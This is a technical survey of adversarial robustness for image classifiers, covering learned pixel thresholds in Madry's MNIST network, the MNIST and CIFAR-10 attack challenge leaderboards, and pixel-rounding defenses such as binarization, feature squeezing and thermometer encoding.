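With α = 1, β = 0.7 and ε = 0.3, a pixel at 0.35 gives an output of 0 because 0.35 − 0.7 is negative. The attacker can raise the pixel to 0.65 at most, which is still below 0.7, so the output stays at 0. The same holds for any pixel that starts below β − ε, here 0.4. A pixel at 0.45 can reach 0.75, which gives an output of 0.05.

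This condition, as stated by Mądry and colleagues, is exact only when α is 1. In general the cut-off is β/α, and the attacker has no effect on pixels below β/α − ε. The difference matters for the real network, whose weights are reported in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. If the filters are written as ReLU(α(x − c)), where c is the cut-off, two have c = 0.3, with α of roughly 0.6 and 1.34, and the third has c = 0.7, with α of about 0.86. The strongest has β of about 0.40, so a pixel at 0.05 would be safe if the limit were β − ε. In fact the attacker can raise it to 0.35, past the cut-off at 0.3. Only a pixel at exactly 0 is fully protected from that filter, but most MNIST pixels are at or very near 0.

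The table shows the outputs of these filters for a blank pixel and an ink pixel, before and after the largest change the attacker may make, and at a budget of 0.35, slightly above the budget used in training.

| Pixel | 0.6(x − 0.3) | 1.34(x − 0.3) | 0.86(x − 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank, raised to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ink, at 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Ink, lowered to 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
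| Blank, raised to 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Ink, lowered to 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0 |

The cut-offs lie at ε and 1 − ε, the highest value a blank pixel can reach and the lowest value a solid ink pixel can fall to. Within the training budget, the attacker can therefore fade strokes but cannot make blank pixels produce a signal. Fading removes up to 43% of solid ink's signal in the first two filters and all of it in the third, but the first two still separate ink from blank. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) later built the same cut-offs into a network by hand, as ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). Grey pixels along the edges of strokes are still vulnerable. For example, the attacker can raise a pixel from 0.2 to 0.5, which increases the strongest filter's output from 0 to 0.27.

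Having a single weight per filter probably matters because the cut-off then applies to each pixel separately. If a filter instead summed all 25 pixels of its patch with equal weights, an attacker could raise every pixel of a blank patch to 0.3 and bring the total to 7.5. A clean patch with seven or eight pixels of solid ink has about the same total, so no cut-off on the sum could distinguish the two.

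The later layers changed too. In the second layer, only the filters connected to the three working channels had any effect. In the final layer, the biases, which make each digit more or less likely to be predicted, varied widely between digits but were similar in both robust networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack and that the network becomes less likely to predict them.

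Only three of the 32 first-layer filters are active, which is in some tension with the finding that robustness requires capacity. The first layer does not need 32 filters to store the solution. The extra width may be useful in later layers, or it may make the thresholds easier to find during training, but the published experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Other researchers found the same kind of filter. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes a retrained network of the same design that kept 90.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 on 1,000 test images. Many of its first-layer filters had a single non-zero weight, while networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks had no such filters. According to the paper, the number of these filters does not predict how robust a network is or whether its gradients are masked. *Adversarial Robustness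 Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov, 2022) examined 71 public robust models trained on three image data sets and also found many thresholding filters in the first layer. Adversarial training can therefore produce thresholds in other networks too, but MNIST also has a wide, nearly empty range of pixel values in which to place them.

That range also explains why the ℓ∞ figures are trustworthy even though a threshold can mask gradients. Most pixels start at 0 or 1, so within the budget they stay between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1, and hardly any cross a cut-off. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* describes the resulting loss surface as smooth but flat, and says gradient attacks navigate it effectively. The gradient through the three filters is zero at a blank pixel, but an attacker limited to 0.3 could gain almost nothing by changing that pixel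 anyway.

### Just past the training budget

Mądry and colleagues also attacked both networks with budgets not used in training. Accuracy was equal or higher below the training budget. On MNIST it dropped sharply just above ε = 0.3, while on CIFAR-10 it declined smoothly beyond 8/255. They suggest that the MNIST thresholds may be tuned to the exact ε used in training.

The filter weights make that explanation convincing. At a budget of 0.35, a blank pixel can add 0.07 to the strongest filter's output, while at 0.3 it could add nothing. A solid ink pixel faded as far as the budget allows still gives 0.47, about as much as seven raised blank pixels. But going by the pixel counts of Eykholt and colleagues, an MNIST image has roughly 640 pixels near 0 and only 63 near 1. Over the whole image, the attacker could therefore put more signal into the background than the strokes have left. This is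 a crude comparison, because later layers also respond to where the signal is. Still, it shows how an extra 0.05 can let the attacker use most of the image at once.

PGD can also get past the cut-off. At ε = 0.35, a random start puts about one blank pixel in 14 above it, where the gradient is no longer zero, so the attack has a direction to follow. Robustness on photographs does not drop this suddenly as ε grows, probably because their colour values are spread over the whole range, so each increase in ε gives the attacker a little more influence everywhere.

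Some critics called the network overfitted because it was weak against changes measured by other distances, such as ℓ1 and ℓ2. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* calls that charge "somewhat unfair", because the network resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, as it was trained to do. The same argument applies to larger ℓ∞ budgets, since Mądry and colleagues had claimed nothing about 0.35. But accuracy drops sharply just above 0.3, so the 89.3% figure applies only to that budget.

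Madry and his coauthors discovered and published the thresholds themselves, and stressed that adversarial training alone had produced them. When they wrote the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. They saw the thresholds as evidence that the method works, since it had produced a sensible defense that people could recognize afterwards.

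They concluded that their findings "give us hope that adversarially robust deep learning models may be within current reach". They called the MNIST networks very robust and the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and expected larger networks to improve it. The CIFAR-10 result supports a modest version of that hope, because the method did carry over to photographs, and later networks have passed 45.8%. The MNIST result supports it less well than the 89.3% suggests. If most of that robustness came from the gap between blank and inked pixels, it is weak evidence of how far the same training could go on images without such a gap. The group published the code and invited researchers to attack both networks so that others could test their claim.

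## The MNIST challenge, 2017 to 2022

Most defenders before 2017 had attacked their own models, often with weak attacks. The MNIST challenge gave that job to outsiders who wanted the attacks to succeed. On the contest page, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) said the goal was to "clarify the state-of-the-art for adversarial robustness on MNIST". They hoped later work on defenses would use the same format, to make results easier to reproduce and compare. In the conference version of their paper, Madry and colleagues also cited the contest as support for their claim that secure neural networks were within reach.

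### The rules

The organizers released the training code and architecture but kept the network's weights and random seed secret. They also published a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, so once the organizers released the weights, anyone could check that they had not swapped in a different network.

Each entry was a file containing altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images. Every pixel had to stay between 0 and 1 and within 0.3 of its original value. Entrants emailed the file to the organizers, whose script checked these limits and counted the images that the network still classified correctly. The organizers replied with the overall accuracy and the network's prediction for each image. An entry that beat all earlier ones went to the top of the leaderboard, and the organizers might also list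 a novel attack that did not beat them. Since every entry covered the whole test set, each image accounted for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on the leaderboard.

The first entries date from 28 June 2017. The organizers planned to run the contest for about two months, extended it to 15 October because of growing interest, and released the network's weights on 19 October. On 6 November they opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks on the same network, and they stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

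### Attacks without the weights

During the first phase, entrants had to rely on adversarial examples that transferred from other networks. To help, the organizers released two networks with the same architecture, one trained against PGD and the other trained normally. The organizers' own attacks on these public networks barely reduced the secret network's accuracy, leaving it between 96.08% and 97.79%. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the secret network's accuracy on unaltered digits as 98.4%.

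Florian Tramèr did better within a week. His first entry was a one-step attack on model B, an architecture from his and his colleagues' paper on ensemble adversarial training, and it left the challenge network with 94.36% accuracy. For his second, he independently trained three copies of the network against PGD and ran PGD against all three. That lowered accuracy to 93.54%, probably because an image that fools several copies depends less on the quirks of any one of them.

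The best black-box entry came on 25 September from AdvGAN, a method that trains one network to generate adversarial examples for another. It reduced the secret network's accuracy to 92.76%, with 724 images misclassified, compared with about 160 when the images were unaltered. Mądry and colleagues counted about fifteen submissions by the time they wrote the conference version.

### What 50 starting points did

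The organizers started the white-box leaderboard with six of their own attacks. One 100-step run of PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 92.52%, only slightly lower than with AdvGAN, which had no access to the weights. Running PGD from 50 random starting points, and counting an image as misclassified if any run succeeded, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. The extra starts removed 2.9 points, more than all later entries combined.

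| White-box entry | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, one start | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 50 starts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Gradient attack on a chosen wrong label | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Interval attacks | February 2019 | 88.42% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
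| Attack with quantized gradients | October 2019 | 88.32% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| PCROS Attack | October 2020 | 88.04% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Progress slowed quickly. The first 16 months took off 1.20 points and the following 30 months only 0.42.

Much of the progress came from tuning ordinary PGD and running it for longer. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) searched over optimizers, losses and step-size schedules for PGD. With the same 100 steps and 50 starts as the organizers' entry, the tuned attack left 89.03% accuracy. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 starts, it left 88.21%. The larger run never appeared on the leaderboard under its own name, but it accounts for 1.41 of the 1.62 points between the organizers'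 best entry and the final one. It needs up to 1.8 million gradient computations per image, compared with 5,000 for the organizers' entry.

The tuned result is a useful baseline because the papers behind the entries often compared their attacks with a much weaker version of PGD. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) altered the test images jointly, adding to each image's own gradient a term that depends on the other altered images. A single run reduced accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with about 92.5% for a single run of PGD. With 50 starts for each attack, the advantage shrank from about two points to 0.83.

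### Choosing the wrong label in advance

An attacker who only wants an error, and does not care which, usually raises the margin loss:

max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} − z_y

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i and y is the correct class. The loss is positive when a wrong class scores higher than y. At each step the gradient targets the wrong class with the highest score, but the attacker may never be able to raise that class's score above y's.

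Suppose an image is a single number that the attacker can shift by δ, anywhere from −1 to 1. Wrong class B scores 1 − 0.8δ below the correct class, and wrong class C scores 1 + 1.2δ below it. If the attack starts at a positive δ, B is closer to the correct class, so the attack moves to δ = 1, where B is still 0.2 below. If it starts at a negative δ, C is closer, so the attack moves to δ = −1, where C scores 0.2 above the correct class. One random start succeeds half the time, and two starts succeed 75% of the time.

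Gowal and colleagues use a toy case of this kind to motivate MultiTargeted. Each restart picks a different wrong class t and raises z_t − z_y, until every wrong class has been tried. In the toy case, two restarts always succeed. Gowal and colleagues proved that if the network is linear within the budget, MultiTargeted finds the worst allowed change in as many restarts as there are wrong classes, which is nine for MNIST. The May 2018 entry, which attacked the difference in scores for an "optimally chosen" label, seems to have used a similar idea more than a year earlier.

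MultiTargeted did not help on the contest network. With equal numbers of gradient computations, it left accuracy at 88.43%, while tuned PGD left it at 88.21%. The 88.36% on the leaderboard comes from a version that alternates MultiTargeted with the ordinary margin loss. To explain this, Gowal and colleagues compared the gradients of the class scores at many random points around test images, and found that they varied much more for the MNIST network than for comparable CIFAR-10 networks. The MNIST network is therefore far from linear near the test images, and an attacker gains more from extra starting points than from a better loss. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* describes the loss surface of such a network as smooth but flat, which is hard to reconcile with this account. Thresholds would produce flat regions that meet at sharp bends, and such a surface might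 look either flat or far from linear depending on where it is measured.

### Starting points that differ in their outputs

PGD's random starts differ in pixel values, but the network may produce nearly the same output for all of them. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, choose starting points that vary the output. Their method, Output Diversified Initialization, draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and takes two gradient steps to raise the weighted sum of the class scores. The attack then continues as ordinary PGD. Each restart draws new weights, which pushes the scores in a different direction.

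On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the class scores of the starting points were an average distance of 6.41 apart, compared with 0.38 for uniform random starts. With the same number of gradient computations, changing the starting points lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10, but only from 90.31% to 90.21% on the MNIST contest network. The entry of 88.13% needed 1,000 steps and 1,000 restarts.

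Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the method helps more on networks with more non-linear layers, where varying the pixels is a less reliable way to vary the outputs. That fits the size of the two networks but is hard to reconcile with the finding that the CIFAR-10 networks are more linear near each image. Of the two explanations, only Gowal and colleagues' rests on a direct measurement of how the networks behave within the budget. A later paper, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), groups the two methods together as ways of varying a network's outputs and notes that both depend on several restarts.

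### Looking at a region instead of a point

PGD uses only the slope at the current image. Interval attacks, by Wang and colleagues, use the slope over a small box of images around it. The slope comes from a technique used to prove robustness, which calculates upper and lower limits on a network's output for every input in a region. The limits are two parallel lines. If the lines for an input x between 0 and 1 are 2x and 2x + 3, their common slope, 2, is the "interval gradient", and the attack steps in that direction.

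This could help because of the thresholds in the contest network's first layer. Suppose a filter computes max(0, 1.34(x − 0.3)) and a grey pixel has the value 0.2. The slope there is zero, so PGD gets no gradient for the pixel through this filter. Over a box from 0.1 to 0.4, however, the filter's output reaches 0.13, and the tightest pair of parallel lines around it has a slope of about 0.45. The interval attack would therefore raise the pixel if the filter's output helps the wrong class.

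A very small box gives no more information than the ordinary gradient, while a large one gives limits so loose that their slope can point the wrong way. At each step, the attack therefore enlarges the box until the limits no longer rule out an error inside it or the box reaches half the budget. After several steps, it runs PGD from the resulting image to find an actual error.

On 1,024 test digits, the interval attack fooled the contest network 11.6% of the time, compared with 7.2% for 40-step PGD. Wang and colleagues present this as a 61% improvement, but the improvement over the organizers' 50-start PGD on the leaderboard is about 12%.

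Their more telling experiment used two digits on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded. PGD failed on both from 100,000 random starts, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, just as Mądry and colleagues had observed in 2017. From the same number of random starts, the interval attack found more than 50,000 errors. Tight clustering therefore does not guarantee that PGD has come close to the worst case for a given image. Because the interval attack was already known to win on these digits, the experiment does not show how common such digits are. The leaderboard suggests that they are rare.

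### Square Attack

The gradient attacks on the leaderboard all share a weakness if the gradients mislead. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid it by never computing a gradient. Their attack sends images to the network, reads its class scores and searches at random:

1. It changes every column of the image by +ε or −ε, choosing the sign for each column at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position and sets every pixel in it to its original value plus ε, or every pixel to its original value minus ε, clipped to the range 0 to 1.
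3. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over its closest rival shrinks, and otherwise undoes it.
4. It repeats the last two steps with smaller and smaller squares until the network makes an error or the queries run out.

The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters process small square patches. For a given number of altered pixels, a square completely covers more of these patches than any other shape. On MNIST, the squares began at 25 by 25 pixels, which is most of the image, and ended at 2 by 2.

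The search moves pixels directly between the ends of their allowed range, so a flat stretch in the loss does not stop it. A pixel that starts at 0.2 can go straight from 0 to 0.5, past the cut-off at 0.3, if that helps the attack.

With 20,000 queries per run and 50 runs per image, Square Attack reduced the contest network's accuracy to 88.25%, beating MultiTargeted, the interval attacks and the first Distributionally Adversarial Attack, all of which used the network's weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested it on an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a later variant of adversarial training. It reduced that network's accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best previous white-box attack. They also report that Square Attack beat the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in tests of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes Square Attack.

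A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of masked gradients. The evidence of masking here is slight, since Square Attack beat MultiTargeted by only 11 images out of 10,000, and both tuned PGD and PGD with diversified starts did slightly better than Square Attack. Gradients on this network are somewhat unreliable for ℓ∞ changes, but enough restarts make up for it.

The same paper reports serious masking in two defenses under the same budget. Clean logit pairing trains a network to keep its raw scores similar across images, and logit squeezing trains it to keep them small. On MNIST, a single run of PGD left them with 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy, but 10,000 restarts reduced that to 4.1% and 5.0%. One run of Square Attack did about as well, leaving 6.1% and 2.6%.

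### How far the claim held

From November 2017 to August 2021, outside attackers lowered the contest network's accuracy from 89.62% to 88.00%, a difference of 162 images. Mądry and colleagues had claimed more than 89% accuracy for a sister network against the strongest attacks they had. Under the rules they set, their claim held to within about a point and a half.

The leaderboard supports this better than the original ℓ∞ tests did, because those tests used only attacks that followed gradients of the network or a substitute. By 2021 the list included attacks guided by gradients of several losses, by limits computed over whole regions, and by random trial and error. The best attack of each kind reduced the network's accuracy to between 88.0% and 88.5%. If many more adversarial examples existed within the budget, such different methods would probably not have produced such similar results.

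The 88.00% figure is still a slightly loose upper bound because it counts only the errors in a single file. Gowal and colleagues combined the successes of three of their attacks and got 88.18%, with three fewer images classified correctly than under their best attack alone. Combining the files behind all the entries would also lower the 88.00%, though perhaps not by much.

The contest also tested just one network against one kind of change. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) complained that the limit of 0.3 discouraged attacks designed for other distances, and they fooled the network once they ignored that limit. Their result does not refute anything the leaderboard recorded.

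### The CIFAR-10 challenge

The group opened a second contest in July 2017, for a network trained on CIFAR-10. On its page, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set the same rules, except that entrants could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The organizers released these weights in December 2017. Several groups attacked both contest networks, which allows a direct comparison:

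| Attack | MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Best black-box entry | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| PGD, one start | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD, several starts | 89.62% (50) | 45.21% (10) |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| PGD, heavily tuned | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted, combined with PGD | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | 88.13% | 44.00% |

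The CIFAR-10 claim held about as well as the MNIST one. Switching from PGD with several starts to PGD with diversified starts lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 1.21 points and the MNIST network's by 1.49. The contests therefore give similar reason to trust both accuracies, and the 44-point gap between them does not come from weak attacks on MNIST. The leaderboards can't explain the gap, because they test only how close a measured accuracy is to the true one.

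Keeping the weights secret mattered far more on CIFAR-10's photographs than on MNIST. The best black-box entry left the CIFAR-10 network 16 percentage points more accurate than one run of PGD did, compared with a quarter of a point on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figure may make the defense look stronger than it is, though, because it comes from the organizers' own attack. Mądry and colleagues report that no outside submission beat that attack.

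The attacks also rank differently on the two networks. On MNIST, heavily tuned PGD beat MultiTargeted, and diversified starts needed a million gradient computations per image to fool another eight images. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted beat tuned PGD by almost half a percentage point with about the same computation. Diversified starts did slightly better still, with 3,000 gradient computations per image instead of 180,000. Someone who developed attacks only on MNIST would have had little reason to keep either method.

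## Rounding pixels as a defense

The contest network learned its thresholds through adversarial training, which is slow. A defender can instead put a hand-written threshold in front of an ordinary network with almost no extra computation. Several groups tried this between 2016 and 2018, first on scanned digits and later on photographs.

### Binarization as document preprocessing

Handwriting-recognition software commonly binarizes a scan, turning every pixel pure black or pure white, before classifying it. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, argued that routine steps like this already neutralize adversarial examples. For example, an attacker who alters digits to change the amount on a paper check needs the alterations to still work after a scanner slightly shifts, blurs and crops the digits and software cleans up the scan.

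They tested the argument on a small convolutional network with 98.96% accuracy on clean MNIST digits. The adversarial digits came from the fast gradient sign method and from a variant that follows the raw gradient instead of its sign. For the sign method, the attack raised ε on each digit only until the network made an error, so the network started with 0% accuracy on these digits. Shifting them one pixel to the right raised accuracy to 65.29%. Trimming one row and one column and resizing the image raised it to 78.28%. Binarizing them, with a cut-off set from each image's grey values, raised it to 99.24%, and accuracy after binarization was the same for the variant. On clean digits, binarization lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

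Graese and colleagues concluded that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". Their test does not support a claim that broad. Their attack stopped at the first error, which left the digits barely misclassified, so a one-pixel shift undid two thirds of the attacks. The attack also ignored the binarization step, so the 99.24% applies to an attacker who does not know about the defense. They conceded that scanning offers no protection when an attacker can submit the image file directly. On ImageNet photographs they tried only the simulated scanner effects, without binarization, and the network labeled 63% of the adversarial images correctly.

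### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned the idea into a general defense. They reasoned that image files distinguish far more inputs than a classifier needs, and that the surplus gives an attacker room to work in. A grey value stored in 8 bits has 256 possible levels. Cutting it to 1 bit leaves two, which is binarization. For k evenly spaced levels, the rounding step is

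T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)·x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With eight levels, a value of 0.40 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43.

They used this mainly to detect adversarial examples. The network classifies both the original image and a "squeezed" copy, and the system rejects the image if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. Combining reduced bit depth with smoothing, they detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The examples came from eleven attacks, none of which was designed to get around the defense.

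*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), a follow-up note, tests the defense against the stronger attacks of Carlini and Wagner. It replaces bit-depth reduction with median smoothing over 2-by-2 squares, which had worked better against these attacks in preliminary tests. The detector was 98.8% accurate on MNIST and falsely flagged 1.7% of clean digits. On CIFAR-10 it was 87.5% accurate and falsely flagged 20.3% of clean photographs. Xu, Evans and Qi attributed the gap to their CIFAR-10 network, which classified only 78.3% of clean test photographs correctly.

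Xu and colleagues also observed that attacks designed to change an image as little as possible are easy to undo because the changes are so small. This fits the one-pixel shift too. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the squeezing, though they expected adaptation to be difficult.

### A gradient through a staircase

If an attacker adapts by including the rounding step in the attack, ordinary PGD barely changes the image. A rounded pixel is a step function of the original pixel value, so its gradient is zero except at the jumps.

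Athalye and colleagues work around the rounding with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of the rounding function. The simplest approximation, which treats rounding as if it did nothing, was enough to break bit-depth reduction completely on ImageNet.

They had to build a different stand-in for thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018. This defense replaces each colour value with a row of l zeros and ones, in which the k-th entry is 1 if the value exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. After ordinary rounding, the network still receives a single number for each colour value and tends to respond in proportion to it. A thermometer code lets the network weight each level separately, which Buckman and colleagues hoped would break the near-linear behaviour that the fast gradient sign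 method exploits.

Because gradient steps do not apply directly to zeros and ones, Buckman and colleagues devised their own attack on the encoded values. Against that attack, at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the encoding kept 50% accuracy alone and 80% with adversarial training. Had it reflected real robustness, the 80% would have been far above the 45.8% of the original PGD-trained network. But accuracy fell from 80% to 67% in their own black-box test, which used examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network. This drop pointed to masked gradients.

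Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp that is zero up to k/l and then rises with the colour value. Their attack reduced accuracy with the encoding alone to 1% at half the usual budget and 0% at the full budget. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below what the same training achieves without the encoding. They attribute this gap to training on an attack too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

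### How robust is a binarized MNIST network?

On MNIST, the attacker can change much less of the rounded input even when the gradient problem is solved, because at ε = 0.3 only about 47 of the 784 pixels can cross a cut-off of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues binarized the inputs of an ordinary convolutional network, trained without adversarial examples, and attacked it with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. The network still classified at least 88.6% of the digits correctly, close to the 89.3% of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues therefore described ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST as having a simple "closed-form" solution, and asked why adversarial training needs so much effort to find something similar.

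They do not say how their attack got past the zero gradient of the rounding step. It must have used some workaround, because otherwise it would have left the digits unchanged and the error rate near 1%. A poor workaround would find fewer errors and make the network look more robust than it is.

Later measurements came out lower. Eykholt and colleagues binarized the input of an ordinary network with the Madry architecture and attacked it with 100-step PGD from 20 random starts. Accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 74.64%, compared with 0% without binarization. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, used a stand-in that bends around the steps of the staircase:

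g(x) = Σ cₜ · exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ exp(−α|x − cₜ|)

Here c₁ to cₖ are the allowed levels, and α sets how closely the curve follows the staircase. With levels 0 and 1 and α = 10, the value Chen and colleagues used on MNIST, a pixel at 0.4 maps to 0.12 and a pixel at 0.5 maps to 0.5. At a blank pixel the slope is only about 0.001, but PGD uses only the slope's sign, so the pixel still moves by a full step. In their tests against this attack, an ordinary network kept 75.39% accuracy with the rounding step in front of it, and 80.91% when also retrained on rounded digits.

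| MNIST network without adversarial training | How the attack got a gradient | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Binarized, Tramèr and colleagues | not stated | at least 88.6% |
| Binarized and retrained, Chen and colleagues | smooth curve | 80.91% |
| Binarized, Chen and colleagues | smooth curve | 75.39% |
| Binarized, Eykholt and colleagues | not stated for this network | 74.64% |
| Hand-built thresholds, Mądry and colleagues | ordinary PGD | 0% |

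The figures in the middle of the table agree better than they seem to. Eykholt and colleagues also tested their network during training with a single PGD run per digit. It reached 80%, much like the retrained network of Chen and colleagues, who mention no restarts. Extra starts probably account for the five-point difference. Tramèr and colleagues used a different architecture, so part of their network's lead may be real, but their 88.6% is the least trustworthy of these numbers because the strength of the attack is unknown.

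The thresholds that Mądry and colleagues copied into a network by hand work differently from rounding steps, which may explain why their 0% in the last row seems to contradict all the other results. They ignore changes below the cut-off but pass on every change above it. Fading solid ink from 1 to 0.7, for example, lowers the strongest filter in the trained network from 0.94 to 0.54, while a rounding step at 0.5 still gives 1. A hand-built network of this kind therefore leaves the attacker with some control over all the ink in the digit, and with a usable gradient. Adversarial training had also taught the later layers of the original network to cope with faded strokes, but the copy had no such training. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Mądry and colleagues give few details of what they built.

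The binarized results show that a network trained without adversarial examples can achieve most of the ℓ∞ robustness that adversarial training gives on MNIST. Its accuracy under attack is at most 75%, though, well short of the 88% reached with adversarial training.

Combining binarization with adversarial training worked better than either alone. Eykholt and colleagues adversarially trained a binarized network, using Athalye and colleagues' workaround for the gradient, and it kept about 91% accuracy at ε = 0.3. It reached 90% after 19 minutes of training, compared with 273 minutes for the same network without binarization. The difference in accuracy was larger just past the training budget. At ε = 0.35, the Madry network kept 34.88% accuracy, the binarized ordinary network 64.11% and the combination 87.13%. Binarized networks decline gradually because their cut-off is in the middle of the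 range. Going from 0.3 to 0.35 exposes only about ten more pixels, whereas it exposes the entire background in a network with a learned cut-off at 0.3.

### The arithmetic of rounding a photograph

Photographs have no empty range of values in which to put a cut-off. Suppose their colour values are spread evenly and the defense rounds them to levels a distance w apart. The rounding boundaries are then also w apart, and an attacker with budget ε can push any value within ε of a boundary across it. This affects a fraction 2ε/w of the values, or all of them if 2ε/w exceeds 1.

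At ε = 8/255, every boundary has an exposed strip 16 steps wide. With eight levels, the boundaries are about 36 steps apart and 44% of the values are exposed. With sixteen levels, they are 17 steps apart and 94% are exposed. A defender can shrink the exposed share only by using fewer levels, which degrades the image. With two levels per colour channel, a photograph has only eight possible colours. The table lists the exposed share and the accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, for an ordinary network before and after retraining on rounded images.

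| Levels per channel | Share exposed at ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 38.30% | 80.38% |
| 8 | 44% | 83.66% | 92.27% |
| 16 | 94% | 92.71% | 94.22% |
| 32 | 100% | 94.40% | 94.81% |
| 256 (no rounding) | – | 95.01% | – |

Two levels expose the same 6% of values that binarization exposes on MNIST, but this small share does not by itself make a network robust, even one that tolerates the loss of colour, because a value that crosses a boundary jumps by the whole distance w. If the attacker wants to raise the values, a share ε/w of them lies close enough below a boundary to cross it, and each one that crosses rises by w. The average rise is (ε/w) × w = ε, exactly what the attacker could have achieved without rounding. With eight levels, 22% of the values jump by 36 steps, and with two levels, 3% jump by 255, so the average rise is 8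 steps in both cases.

Rounding therefore does not reduce an attacker's effect on a weighted sum of pixels when pixel values are evenly spread, but it does on MNIST. The fast gradient sign method relies on this effect. Roughly half of the 47 exposed pixels lie below the cut-off, and raising all of those increases the average pixel value by about 0.03. Without rounding, the attacker could raise almost the whole background by 0.3, which increases the average by about 0.25. This is a rough guide, since deep networks compute more than one weighted sum, but it suggests that rounding helps on MNIST because few pixels have values near the cut-off.

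### Rounding on five data sets

Chen and colleagues measured how much rounding helps on data sets of increasing difficulty. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing and has more intermediate greys. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. For each data set, they put the rounding step in front of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and attacked both through the smooth curve. The table shows accuracy under attack without and with rounding, before any retraining.

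| Data set (levels) | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2) | 0% → 75.39% at ε = 0.3 | 92.72% → 97.32% at ε = 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (2) | 0% → 38.07% at ε = 0.1 | 71.53% → 66.52% at ε = 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (8) | 4.20% → 9.12% at ε = 2/255 | 45.50% → 46.80% at ε = 8/255 |
| GTSRB (8) | 7.83% → 18.28% at ε = 8/255 | 74.34% → 74.46% at ε = 8/255 |
| ImageNet (8) | 27.50% → 30.80% at ε = 1/255 | 5.20% → 12.90% at ε = 4/255 |

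Rounding makes an ordinary network seriously robust only on MNIST. Fashion-MNIST may be the most informative comparison, because it has the same image size, number of classes and number of training images. Rounding gained half as much robustness there, with a third of the MNIST perturbation budget, and it lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%. It also made the adversarially trained network worse.

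Rounding's gains of about one point on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are too small to trust. On the CIFAR-10 contest network, moving from one PGD start to ten lowered accuracy by almost two points, and rounding can only make an attacker's gradients worse. The 97.32% accuracy on MNIST also calls for caution, because the unrounded baseline of 92.72% matches the MNIST contest network's accuracy after a single PGD run, and 50 starts lowered that accuracy by another three points.

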